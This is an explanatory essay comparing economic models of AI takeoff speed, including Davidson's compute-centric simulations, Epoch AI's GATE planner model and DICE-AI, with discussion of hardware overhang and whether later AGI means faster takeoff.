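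The results below come from the summary, so its 1% limit on hardware research applies. The limits on compute rarely affect the results, because AGI usually arrives in the simulations before spending reaches them. The ceiling on AI's share of world output therefore matters much less here than in simpler estimates.

The share of the world's compute used by the largest training run grows fastest, but it can only rise so far. In 2022, developers could have raised it by three or four orders of magnitude before it reached a tenth. Davidson expected only one or two orders of magnitude to remain by 2030, because training budgets would grow faster than the supply of chips.

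### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimates takeoff without any help from AI:

takeoff time = effective FLOP gap / speed of crossing it

Takeoff lasts eight years with a gap of four orders of magnitude and an average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The speed is about 0.7 while the largest run's share of compute is still rising, and 0.4 afterwards. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, developers could cross most of it at the faster speed, and takeoff would last less than three years.

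The full simulation first adds obstacles that the simple version leaves out, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, and researchers duplicating one another's work. These lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. The simulation then lets AI do part of the work, which makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster and shortens it to about five years.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the program Epoch wrote for the model and the results of 10,000 simulations. Each simulation drew its inputs at random between a cautious value and an aggressive one. Some inputs tend to move together. For example, if spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chips probably does too.

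Davidson also redrew any inputs that implied the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many cases in which AGI was easy to build but the gap was wide. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median takeoff time fell to about four years. The inputs also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median takeoff time to 2.9 years.

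The last two columns of this table come from a second set of simulations, with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36:

| Percentile | Full automation | Takeoff (years) | Full automation, easier AGI | Takeoff, easier AGI (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
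| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |

Each column is ranked separately, so a row doesn't describe a single simulation. The takeoff times exclude simulations in which full automation comes after 2100.

The simulation's median arrival date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, even though both use the same distribution for how much compute AGI needs. Most of the difference comes from weaker AI speeding up research before AGI arrives.

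A takeoff of about three years doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but much too steep to ski. Davidson's own forecast has nearly the same median, three years, but is more spread out. It gives a 10% chance of a takeoff under four months, partly because AI might improve in a jump that the model can't represent, and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years.

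### Why easier AGI comes with a faster takeoff

In the second set of simulations, AGI arrives about ten years earlier, around 2034, and takeoff is faster, with a median length of 1.7 years, whereas in Erdil's equation an earlier AGI takes off more slowly. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference.

The gap in training compute between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AGI can't be larger than the gap between today's AI and AGI. If AGI needed 10^30 FLOP, that would be only 5.5 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run of 2022. AI that could do 20% of tasks would fall somewhere in between, and the *Takeoff speeds report* puts its gap to AGI at two or three orders of magnitude. If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP or more, the guess rises to five or six.

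The second reason is that a single training run could grow to use a larger share of the world's chips. If AGI is easy to train, AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest run still uses a small fraction of those chips. A rich company or government could then buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If the gap were also a factor of 100, that purchase would cover the whole takeoff.

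Developers could prevent such a leap by making their training runs much larger before AI becomes very capable, which would leave less room for a sudden increase later. But larger runs would probably also bring AGI sooner and leave less time to prepare, so Davidson doesn't recommend this.

How much faster takeoff becomes depends on which tasks we count. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median takeoff time falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7. A shortage of chips may partly explain this. When AGI is easy to train, it can arrive before there is enough compute to run the many copies needed to speed up research.

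The equation for takeoff time does not directly include the dollar size of the economy. If world output were 2.2 times as large and the AI share were the same, the extra money would buy a third of an order of magnitude more compute. At a speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that would bring both the start and the end of takeoff forward by about eight months, without changing its length. None of the seven inputs that Davidson lists as most important for takeoff speed describes the size of the economy. The first two are the training requirement and the gap, followed by how well research can run in parallel and how much it improves software.

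World output might matter even less after AGI. Davidson expects AI to far surpass human ability within about a year of AGI, mainly through better software running on existing chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that doubling software quality might by then take four million years of human research. A hundred million AGIs could do that much work within a month.

With a fixed stock of chips, progress then keeps accelerating only if doubling the total software research ever done more than doubles software quality. The best guess is that each doubling of research produces 1.25 doublings of quality, but the simulations use values from 0.8 to 5, so progress may or may not keep accelerating. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow it.

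### Objections to the model's structure

Some of the model's results come from choices made for convenience in the code. The training requirement and the gap together fix the whole curve that links compute to automation, including the part below 20%. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but 20% automation still needs 10^32. The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, which stretches the curve at both ends. The compute needed to automate 6% of tasks then falls about tenfold, so investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

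There is no obvious reason why the easiest tasks should be easier to automate if the hardest tasks are harder to automate. For example, a forecaster might think that scaling up language models will automate the first 20% of tasks but that AGI also needs expensive training by trial and error. That belief does not imply any particular date for when AI will be able to do 6% of tasks.

Another objection is that a result from the model isn't necessarily a general rule about the world, even if the model's equations are right. For example, Davidson concludes that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. In the model, this follows from widening the gap and changing nothing else. In reality, whatever widens the gap may also make AI less helpful. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, AI may also be a poor substitute for the people who remain in research. With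 suitable values for both changes, the model can produce a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also questions whether software and hardware simply multiply. The advantage of transformers over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the amount of compute. On the reviewer's reading of the data, switching to transformers is worth about 150 times more in a training run of 10^36 FLOP than in one of 10^24. Three changes like that would make software progress several million times more valuable than the model assumes. This is a long extrapolation from one change of design, but other research has also found that some innovations help most at large scale.

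The reviewer wanted the model to let AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, an option that was turned off in the draft. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the AI 30 times larger. Turning the option on makes AGI arrive about five years earlier in the model. Reasoning models released since late 2024 depend on longer thinking, so the reviewer's case looks stronger now.

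Deployment delays are harder to include. Davidson accounts for some of them by narrowing the gap. The reviewer points out that a narrower gap and a delay both shorten the measured takeoff but can lead to very different growth, because a fixed delay prevents the runaway acceleration that a narrower gap allows.

The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model. They suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, or looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

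### Newer inputs, and a comparison with 2026

A re-run in early 2025 used newer data for two inputs, the first of which was the growth of effective compute. In the model's original settings, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or roughly 12-fold a year together. Using this faster rate moves full automation in the best-guess case from 2040 to late 2034.

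The second change was to the training requirement. The re-run assumed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken about 10^27 FLOP to train, measured against the algorithms of 2022. On the model's curve, full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. This change alone gives full automation in 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. Takeoff lasts two to three years instead of about four.

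The 2.5% figure is much less certain than the growth rates. It relies partly on tests in which AI systems matched researchers given about four hours per task, and converting those results into a share of all research takes a lot of judgement. Full automation arrives in about 2035 in a cautious case with 1%, a wider gap and slower growth, and at the end of 2026 in an aggressive case with 10%. The 2026 date is now almost certainly too early.

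Recent data fit the re-run's growth rate far better than the original one. The cost of the most expensive training run has roughly doubled each year since 2023. At that rate, if performance per dollar improves 32% a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, effective compute in the largest run grows about ninefold a year. The algorithms figure is the most uncertain input to this estimate.

The original forecast for spending was also too low. The *Takeoff speeds report* put the cost of the largest training run at about $10 million in 2022 and forecast that it would grow 400-fold, to $4 billion, by 2030. At a steady growth rate, the largest run in 2025 would have cost $94 million, but Grok 4 cost about five times as much. Total spending has also grown faster than in the model, where world spending on compute grows only about 25% a year even after the wake-up. Spending on AI chips grew 63%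 in 2025, although some of that growth displaced spending on other chips that the model also counts.

Investors are therefore already spending as if AI could automate 6% of tasks, but it's hard to tell whether it can. Automating that share would be worth almost $4 trillion a year at 2026 output, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $110 billion a year. Revenue understates what AI could do if companies used it wherever it was profitable, but a gap that large suggests that investors began spending this much before AI reached the 6% threshold.

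Figures for AI research are closer to the re-run, which predicted that AI would be able to do at least 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. GovAI's figure for Anthropic was 26% in August 2026, which is in line with these predictions, but it was still 1% in March 2026. It has risen much faster than the re-run predicted, so part of the match must be luck. Anthropic is also only one company, and its figure counts work that AI did, while the model counts work that AI could readily do.

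The formula for gains from automation agrees reasonably well with Lifland and colleagues' November estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up. If AI automates 26% of research tasks, the formula gives a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5 times.

The model's spending assumptions have held up worst and have the least theory behind them. Davidson describes them as "hacky". Users enter the growth rates and the 6% threshold, and the model doesn't represent investors comparing the cost of a larger training run with what they could earn from it.

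## Letting a model choose how much to invest

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) does represent that comparison. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's world output between consumption and several kinds of investment, knowing that money spent on AI now will raise output later. Users therefore don't enter an AI share or a growth rate for spending.

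The planner chooses the optimal AI share, at which one more dollar for AI would do people as much good as one more dollar of consumption. A ceiling such as Davidson's 10%, by contrast, only limits spending.

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, write the planner's goal as a sum over all future years:

total welfare = sum of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5%, and n is population growth. The constant η, 1.45 by default, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. So the planner wants every investment to return at least β + η × g a year, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows 3% a year, the required return is 9.4%, but if it grows 20%, the required return is 34%. A coming boom makes the planner less willing to save, because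 people will be rich later anyway.

### From money to AI workers

The first of GATE's three modules, AI development, turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips or pay for research that improves chips and software. The equation for software is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is software efficiency, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant fitted to recent progress. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. With φ at 0.32, progress slows by 20% each time efficiency doubles. Progress also slows towards zero as efficiency approaches a limit, which by default is 10,000 times its 2025 level.

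Buying chips quickly makes them more expensive. If x is the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost of each unit is multiplied by:

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Adding a tenth of the existing stock raises the cost by about a third, and adding as much as already exists multiplies the cost by ten. With the paper's starting values, raising hardware spending from $200 billion to $2 trillion would buy about twice as much computing power in the first year, and raising it to $20 trillion would buy four times as much. This still allows faster growth than Davidson's central growth rate, which lets chip output rise by only 25% in a year.

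The second module, automation, splits this compute between training AI and running it. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises with the logarithm of training compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C / C_start) / log(C_full / C_start)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, multiplied by about 300 because AI can make up for some lack of training by thinking for longer. When C reaches C_start, AI begins to take on tasks beyond the 10% that GATE treats as already automated. At C_full, it can do every task, including physical work. The default for C_full is 10^36.5 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, a higher requirement than Davidson's 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

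The remaining compute runs AI workers:

AI workers on a task = compute assigned to it / compute needed to match one person

Matching a year of one person's work takes 10^15 FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 FLOP on the hardest. About 30 H100 chips can perform the larger amount in a year.

The third module covers the wider economy:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, W is the combined work of people and AI, and K is all capital other than computers. A is the general level of technology, which never changes in GATE. The model combines the work on each task, w, so that a shortage in one task holds back the rest:

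W = (average of w^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65)

For example, suppose AI can do half of all tasks and the compute to run it is unlimited. If the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks, W is 5.8 times what it would be without automation, and output roughly triples before anyone adds capital. If they can't move, W is 2.9 times as high and output doubles. The planner can then invest some of the extra output in more AI.

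### What the planner chooses

At the default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025). *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a slightly higher share of 24%, or an optimal investment of $25 trillion in 2025. That is 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which is meant to be spent over several years. The 24% share also exceeds the 10–20% limit suggested by Erdil, who started the GATE project. To spend that much, the planner would have to give up nearly all other investment or cut consumption sharply.

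Most of this spending comes before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho justify it by pointing out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to the owners of AI that could do all their work. Getting that income sooner could be worth a huge investment. This is a good argument for a private investor, but it is incomplete for a social planner, because moving income from workers to AI's owners doesn't make society richer. Only extra output does, though GATE also predicts a great deal of that.

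World output in the default run grows 23% in 2027. More generally, growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Epoch AI describes growth during automation as 2 to 20 times the usual 3%.

The paper doesn't give a year for full automation. The launch post says the world could have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the interactive version for a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and Benzell gave the default date as 2035 or 2040.

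Growth of 23% in 2027 now looks almost impossible. This is mainly evidence that GATE's planner is a poor guide to what real investors do. It isn't a fair test of how GATE links investment to growth, because nobody invested $25 trillion in 2025.

### If full automation needs more compute

GATE's users can set the compute needed for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The table shows how much the effective compute of the largest training run would have to grow from its level at the start of 2025, with the other settings at their defaults.

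| Compute for full automation | Growth before AI takes on more tasks | Growth before AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 6-fold | 60,000-fold |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | 230-fold | 200 million-fold |
| 10^41 FLOP | 24,000-fold | 6 trillion-fold |

When Benzell chose 10^41 FLOP, full automation moved to the second half of the century, but world growth still reached 10% in 2030. This is partly because, as the table shows, moving from the default to 10^41 multiplies the training compute needed for full automation by about 30,000, but multiplies the compute needed for further automation to begin by only about 100. By default, further automation always begins 45% of the way (in orders of magnitude) from the largest training run of early 2025 to the one needed for full automation. The model therefore still predicts a boom fairly soon for someone who thinks the last tasks will be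 extremely hard to automate.

The requirement should also affect the chosen share, because the planner discounts distant gains. Suppose full automation would add $50 trillion a year to output, about as much as workers now earn, and consumption grows 3% a year until then. Achieving full automation one year sooner would be worth about $20 trillion today if it were ten years away, but a little over $1 trillion if it were 40 years away. A planner who expects a late arrival therefore has less reason to spend heavily at the start and more reason to raise the share over time. The difference would be smaller than in this example, because partial automation would also raise output.

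### Why real investors spend less

Unlike real investors, GATE's planner knows exactly which tasks each training run will automate. Epoch built an optional setting that removes some of this foresight. In the version that Potlogea and Ho used, the planner assigns a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks. It can find out whether AI will stop there only by spending enough to reach 30%, because the two possibilities look identical until then.

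Real companies also can't capture all the benefits of their research, because competitors copy it and customers gain from it. A second setting, the R&D wedge, makes research look less productive to the planner by dividing research spending by a constant. Potlogea and Ho set the constant to 10 and found that AI investment in 2025 barely changed. This may be too weak a test, because the wedge applies to research but not to chips, and with λ at 0.14, dividing research spending by 10 makes progress look only 28% slower.

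Turning on both settings lowers the initial share from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than 15 times what the world is investing in AI in 2026. Uncertainty explains a substantial part of the gap between the model's result and actual investment, but less than half.

The cost of expanding quickly can't explain the rest, because the default results already include it. The formula may also overstate that cost. Computing power became cheaper in 2025, even though the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. By the formula, growth that fast should have made computing power more than ten times as expensive as usual.

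A third setting prevents workers replaced by AI from moving to other tasks. This is deliberately extreme, since some people would retrain, but the default assumption that everyone moves instantly is just as unrealistic. With all three settings on, the economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

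Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of robots, and a tendency to assume life will go on as normal. They also accept that investors may see important mistakes in GATE. They still take the results as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. That evidence seems weak while most of the gap remains unexplained.

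### What GATE leaves out

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell assumed that AI could take over a quarter of all work without new machines or buildings. AI would have to automate nearly all of that quarter by 2027 for growth to approach 20%, and there would be no time to build the equipment needed to automate other work.

They also criticised the single planner. Countries disagree about investment, and people save differently at different ages. As AI replaces workers, the roughly two-thirds of income that now goes to labour would pass to the owners of capital, who might save more or less than workers do. Benzell would prefer users to enter a saving rate. That would make GATE easier to understand but also more like Davidson's model, in which users choose how quickly spending rises.

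Another objection was that GATE uses one number for how easily any task can substitute for any other. Nobody knows how well trimming hedges, for example, substitutes for making coffee, and the average may matter less than the few tasks that nothing can replace. Benzell therefore recommends assuming stronger bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho tried much stronger ones and usually still got a huge acceleration within five years. Their result makes the exact number less important, but it doesn't show what would happen if a few tasks were far harder to replace than the rest.

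The most serious problem with the AI share is probably that GATE assumes AI with enough compute can replace manual workers without any robots. Epoch AI lists this assumption among the limitations behind the 20% share. A planner who also had to pay for billions of robots would get less from each AI worker and wait longer for it. Benzell argued that full automation would mean replacing most of the world's equipment, and Fradkin pointed out that the world hasn't yet finished replacing petrol cars with electric ones.

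In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, thezvi objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which matter most for predicting what will happen if there is no takeoff.

Some omissions make growth in GATE too slow. Technology outside AI never improves, so AI can't invent a better battery even if it runs every laboratory in the world. Erdil and colleagues left out such improvements partly because they often lead to infinite output, which makes it hard to calculate an optimal plan. AI also doesn't directly speed up AI research, because progress in chips and software depends on money. Potlogea and Ho therefore say that GATE can't represent an explosion in software that leaves the rest of the economy largely unchanged, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

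GATE is also unreliable around and after full automation. Training has value in the model mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks people do now. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training, even though better AI might do things no person can. The model is therefore little help with takeoff after AGI, but it is more useful for estimating how much AI capacity the world might have built by the time AGI arrives.

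Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The program can also fail to find the best plan, so when a result looks strange, Epoch advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether it still appears.

### A much lower optimal share

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, also use a planner but get far lower shares. Their model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. The output of the AI sector, y, speeds up improvement in general technology, A:

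growth rate of A = baseline rate + θ × (y − y0) × A^(−k)

Here y0 is the AI output already implied by the standard DICE forecast, and k sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. AI also raises the share of income that goes to capital, up to a fixed limit. The model does not include a date on which AGI arrives.

Ye and colleagues consider one kind of AI that affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another that affects it as much as an industrial revolution. In the standard DICE forecast, output per person grows 1.8% a year in 2100.

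| Kind of AI | Growth per person in 2100, before climate damage | Optimal AI share in 2100, weak climate policy | Optimal AI share in 2100, warming kept below 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like earlier information technology | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Like an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Without climate damage, the optimal share for the weaker kind of AI first falls and then rises. Ye and colleagues attribute this to faster technological progress combined with a growing stock of capital. Presumably the planner invests heavily at first because AI capital is scarce and earns a high return. The share can fall once AI capital is more plentiful, then rise as AI makes the economy more productive and capital more valuable. With weak climate policy, the share is about 2% in 2050.

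GATE's planner would have spent 24% in 2025. The figures differ mainly because GATE assumes AI will eventually replace all human work, while DICE-AI assumes a much smaller effect on growth. An optimal share mostly reflects what the modeller already believes about AI's value, so it can't settle how much AI is worth. Actual AI investment is much closer to DICE-AI's figure for the weaker kind of AI than to GATE's. Investors may expect AI to have only a modest effect, or they may expect a larger one but be unable to finance the investment or keep the profits.

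DICE-AI also shows that the share could depend on conditions that have little to do with AI. If AI is like an industrial revolution, keeping warming below 2°C raises the optimal share in 2100 from 5.1% to 12.7%, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the return on AI capital. With world output unchanged, this would multiply the AI budget by about 2.5, slightly more than 30 years of 3% economic growth would.

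## Whether later arrival means faster takeoff

Two of the main models differ on whether a later AGI would take off faster. If a tenth of world output goes to AI, Erdil's equation gives a takeoff of 22 months for AGI in 2028 and 14 months for AGI in 2060. In Davidson's simulations, AGI that is easier to train arrives about ten years earlier and also takes off faster.

Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. In his essay for Metaculus, Erdil claims only that later means faster if all else is equal, so he compares economies of different sizes while holding AI itself fixed. Davidson varies how hard AGI is to train and uses a simulation to calculate when it arrives, so AGI that arrives late in his results was usually hard to build.

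The date AGI arrives affects takeoff speed only through what happens before then. If everyone slept for 20 years and then carried on exactly where they had left off, AGI would come 20 years later and take off at the same speed. A forecaster therefore has to ask why AGI was late.

### Before AGI and after it

Part of Davidson's result comes from how he correlated the inputs to his simulations. A simulation that draws a high training requirement for AGI also tends to draw a wide gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. A low requirement tends to come with fast growth in investment, because spending starts from a lower base. Both correlations are sensible guesses, but they build in some tendency for late AGI to take off slowly.

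But in the same model, narrowing the gap while holding the training requirement fixed delays AGI and speeds up takeoff. Davidson thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2060, the likely explanation is a high training requirement combined with a narrow gap. So even a very late AGI need not take off slowly in his model.

The two models also measure different periods. Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Erdil's begins. AGI that is hard to train could have a slow approach and a fast aftermath, because the chips that trained it can then run copies of it:

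copies = training compute / (length of the training run × compute per second to run one AGI)

Davidson's best guess is that one AGI takes 10^16 FLOP per second to run. With a training run of about four months, or 10^7 seconds, the formula gives:

| Compute needed to train AGI | Copies that the training chips could run |
|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 100,000 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 10 million |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10 trillion |

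Davidson warns that below 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies of the AGI to speed up research much. An early AGI could therefore be followed by a rather slow takeoff.

The table probably exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that every AGI costs the same to run. If AGI is hard to train because it has to be a bigger model, each copy will also cost more to run. Under the rule that a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, raising the training requirement a millionfold raises the running cost a thousandfold. The number of copies then grows a thousandfold instead of a millionfold.

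### Why AGI might be late

AGI might be late because it needs far more compute than anyone can now afford. Developers would then keep raising their spending until they could raise it no further. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that part of AI's current growth comes from rising budgets, which are harder to multiply once they are large. The approach to AGI would therefore probably be slow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also expects a slower takeoff if AI does not take over AI research until 2045, after years as an ordinary part of the economy.

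If AGI is delayed because a necessary idea is missing, chips will still get cheaper every year. By the time somebody has the idea, there may be far more computing power than the first AGI needs. Investors who have waited decades may also be spending little on AI, so they could spend more.

The effect of a pause depends on what governments or companies restrict. Suppose they limit the size of training runs for ten years but don't restrict chipmakers. If computing per dollar improves 32% a year, the budget that paid for a run at the limit at the start would buy 16 times as much compute when the limit ends. Limiting chip production as well would prevent most of this increase, and lifting the limit on training runs in steps would spread the increase over years.

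In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Slower model development wouldn't by itself stop companies from buying chips.

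If an investment collapse cut purchases of AI chips by three-quarters and they stayed at that level, then after six years, once the older chips had worn out, the world would have a quarter of the AI chips that steady purchases would have provided. Investors could then raise spending a lot, but at Davidson's central growth rate, chipmakers would need about six years to bring yearly output back to its old level, or somewhat less if they could restart idle production lines.

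| Why AGI is late | World output at arrival | Chips in service | Room to raise AI spending | Approach to AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs much more compute | Larger, perhaps after a boom | Very many | Little | Slow | Fast if AGI is cheap to run |
| An idea is missing | Larger through ordinary growth | Many | Moderate to large | Short | Fast |
| A pause on training | Larger through ordinary growth | Many, unless the pause covers chips | Large | Short if the pause ends suddenly | Fast if chips have piled up |
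| Investment collapses | Larger, but held back by the slump | Few | Large, but chips take years to make | Slow | Slow at first |

World output grows in every row, so it doesn't explain why takeoff is fast in some cases and slow in others. That difference comes mostly from the number of chips and the difficulty of AGI. If the most likely reason for a long wait is a missing idea, late AGI will probably take off fast. If an investment collapse is more likely, takeoff will probably be slow, at least for the first few years.

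### Chips that accumulate before AGI

The idea that spare chips would make a late takeoff faster is older than the current AI boom. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with several prominent AI researchers' argument that cheap computers would outperform the human brain within a few decades, and that human-level AI would follow within about 20 years. Critics usually dispute the second step, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program human-level AI.

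Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk that presented the paper, says AI performance was linked to hardware, but only weakly in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and slow experiments, many of which had to happen in sequence, so ten thousand people probably can't discover in one year what a thousand would discover in ten.

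If hardware is the main limit on building AGI, somebody will build it as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, so AI can improve only about as fast as the hardware supply grows. If ideas are the main limit, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough for AGI. The first AGI will then arrive with a "hardware overhang", which is enough spare computing power to immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

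The overhang could be very large. On Davidson's rough assumptions, the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 could run about five million AGIs. Suppose a missing idea delays AGI until 2060, while the stock of chips grows in line with an economy growing 3% a year and computing per dollar improves 32% a year. The stock could then run about 170 billion AGIs. Economic growth multiplies the number by 2.7, and better chips multiply it by about 12,600. Chips may well not improve that fast for 34 years, but at half that rate the stock could still run about two billion AGIs.

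For this kind of delay, the case for a faster takeoff is much stronger than Erdil's equation implies, and little of that case depends on the larger economy.

The argument that an early takeoff would be soft has held up less well. Training modern AI takes far more compute than running it, so developers who could only just afford to train an AGI might still have enough chips to run a huge number of copies. They could also take over chips from other uses. An early AGI could therefore have a hardware overhang too, although a smaller one. On the other hand, AI has improved since 2010 largely because developers used more compute, so a long delay caused by a missing idea looks less likely than it did then.

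### Would building more chips now slow takeoff?

Sam Altman of OpenAI has used the overhang argument to support reaching AGI soon. On this view, an early AGI with a slow takeoff is safest, and reaching AGI early makes a slow takeoff more likely because fewer spare chips have built up.

People who defend this position also argue that developers would find it easier to coordinate now. There are few leading companies, most of them Western, and they need so much compute that outsiders can easily tell who is building advanced AI. A year during takeoff may also be worth more than a year beforehand, because safety researchers can study powerful systems and governments can respond to what those systems do. It might then be worth giving up some time before AGI for more time during takeoff. But an early AGI with a slow takeoff is still worse than a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff, so the argument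 works only if waiting makes takeoff faster.

Critics reply that an early AGI could also have an overhang, since companies and governments could still spend much more on compute. But unspent money takes years to turn into chips, while developers can switch existing chips to a new task within days. Existing chips are therefore the bigger danger in a takeoff lasting months, though unspent money could matter just as much in one lasting several years.

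The dispute became more concrete when Altman sought trillions of dollars to build chip factories. Supporters said that if each new chip went straight into use, AI would improve steadily and people would notice problems along the way. They also expected highly specialised chips to be of little use to a completely new kind of AI. Opponents answered that the factories could also make general-purpose chips, and that if the worry is a world full of chips when AGI arrives, making more would add to the problem.

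The opponents seem to have the better argument about takeoff speed. If AGI needs a fixed amount of compute, new factories bring AGI sooner, but they also make compute grow faster as AGI approaches, which shortens takeoff. If AGI instead depends on an undiscovered idea, new factories increase the stock of chips available when someone finds it. Building chips early slows takeoff only if it uses up growth that would otherwise have happened during takeoff, for example because factory construction levels off just before AGI.

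### No time for an economic boom

A very early AGI would also be hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that world output should double over four years before it doubles in a single year, as Kokotajlo has pointed out. If AGI arrived in 2030 and growth exploded straight away, the four-year doubling would have to be under way already. Christiano and Cotra mostly took this as a reason to doubt that AGI would come so soon, while Kokotajlo mostly took it as a reason to doubt that takeoff would be slow.

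Recent growth makes the tension worse. If world output grows 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, it would have to grow about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 to double over the four years to the end of 2030. No current forecast shows growth like that. An AGI in the next few years could still pass Christiano's test if the economy responded slowly, with the four-year doubling coming after AGI arrived.

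The reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a rule of thumb for telling slow takeoff from fast. If AI can do anything people can and its output triples every year, total output doubles from two units to four in the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Total output also roughly doubles, from one unit to two, over the previous four years. Takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test if AI output grows less than about threefold a year, and fast if it grows more.

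The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew roughly fourfold between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If AI's output kept growing at that pace until it rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast. The reply predicts a slower takeoff, partly because people and AI will produce more together than separately, and because the supply of machines will grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. If AGI came decades from now, after AI spending had reached its ceiling, AI output might well be growing less than threefold a year. By this measure, too, later arrival could mean a slower takeoff.

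### Better software on the same chips

The size of the economy may hardly matter once AI can do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible loop in which AI that has taken over this research keeps improving its own software on existing hardware.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates this software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it increases chip production. World output matters least for software and most for chip production, which needs factories, machines and power stations.

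A simple equation shows what remains of the economy's effect in the software loop:

growth rate of S = θ × (S × C)^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, C is the stock of chips and θ is a constant. The product S × C represents the amount of research AI can do, because better software and more chips each let more AI researchers run. λ is again the benefit of extra research, and β is the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

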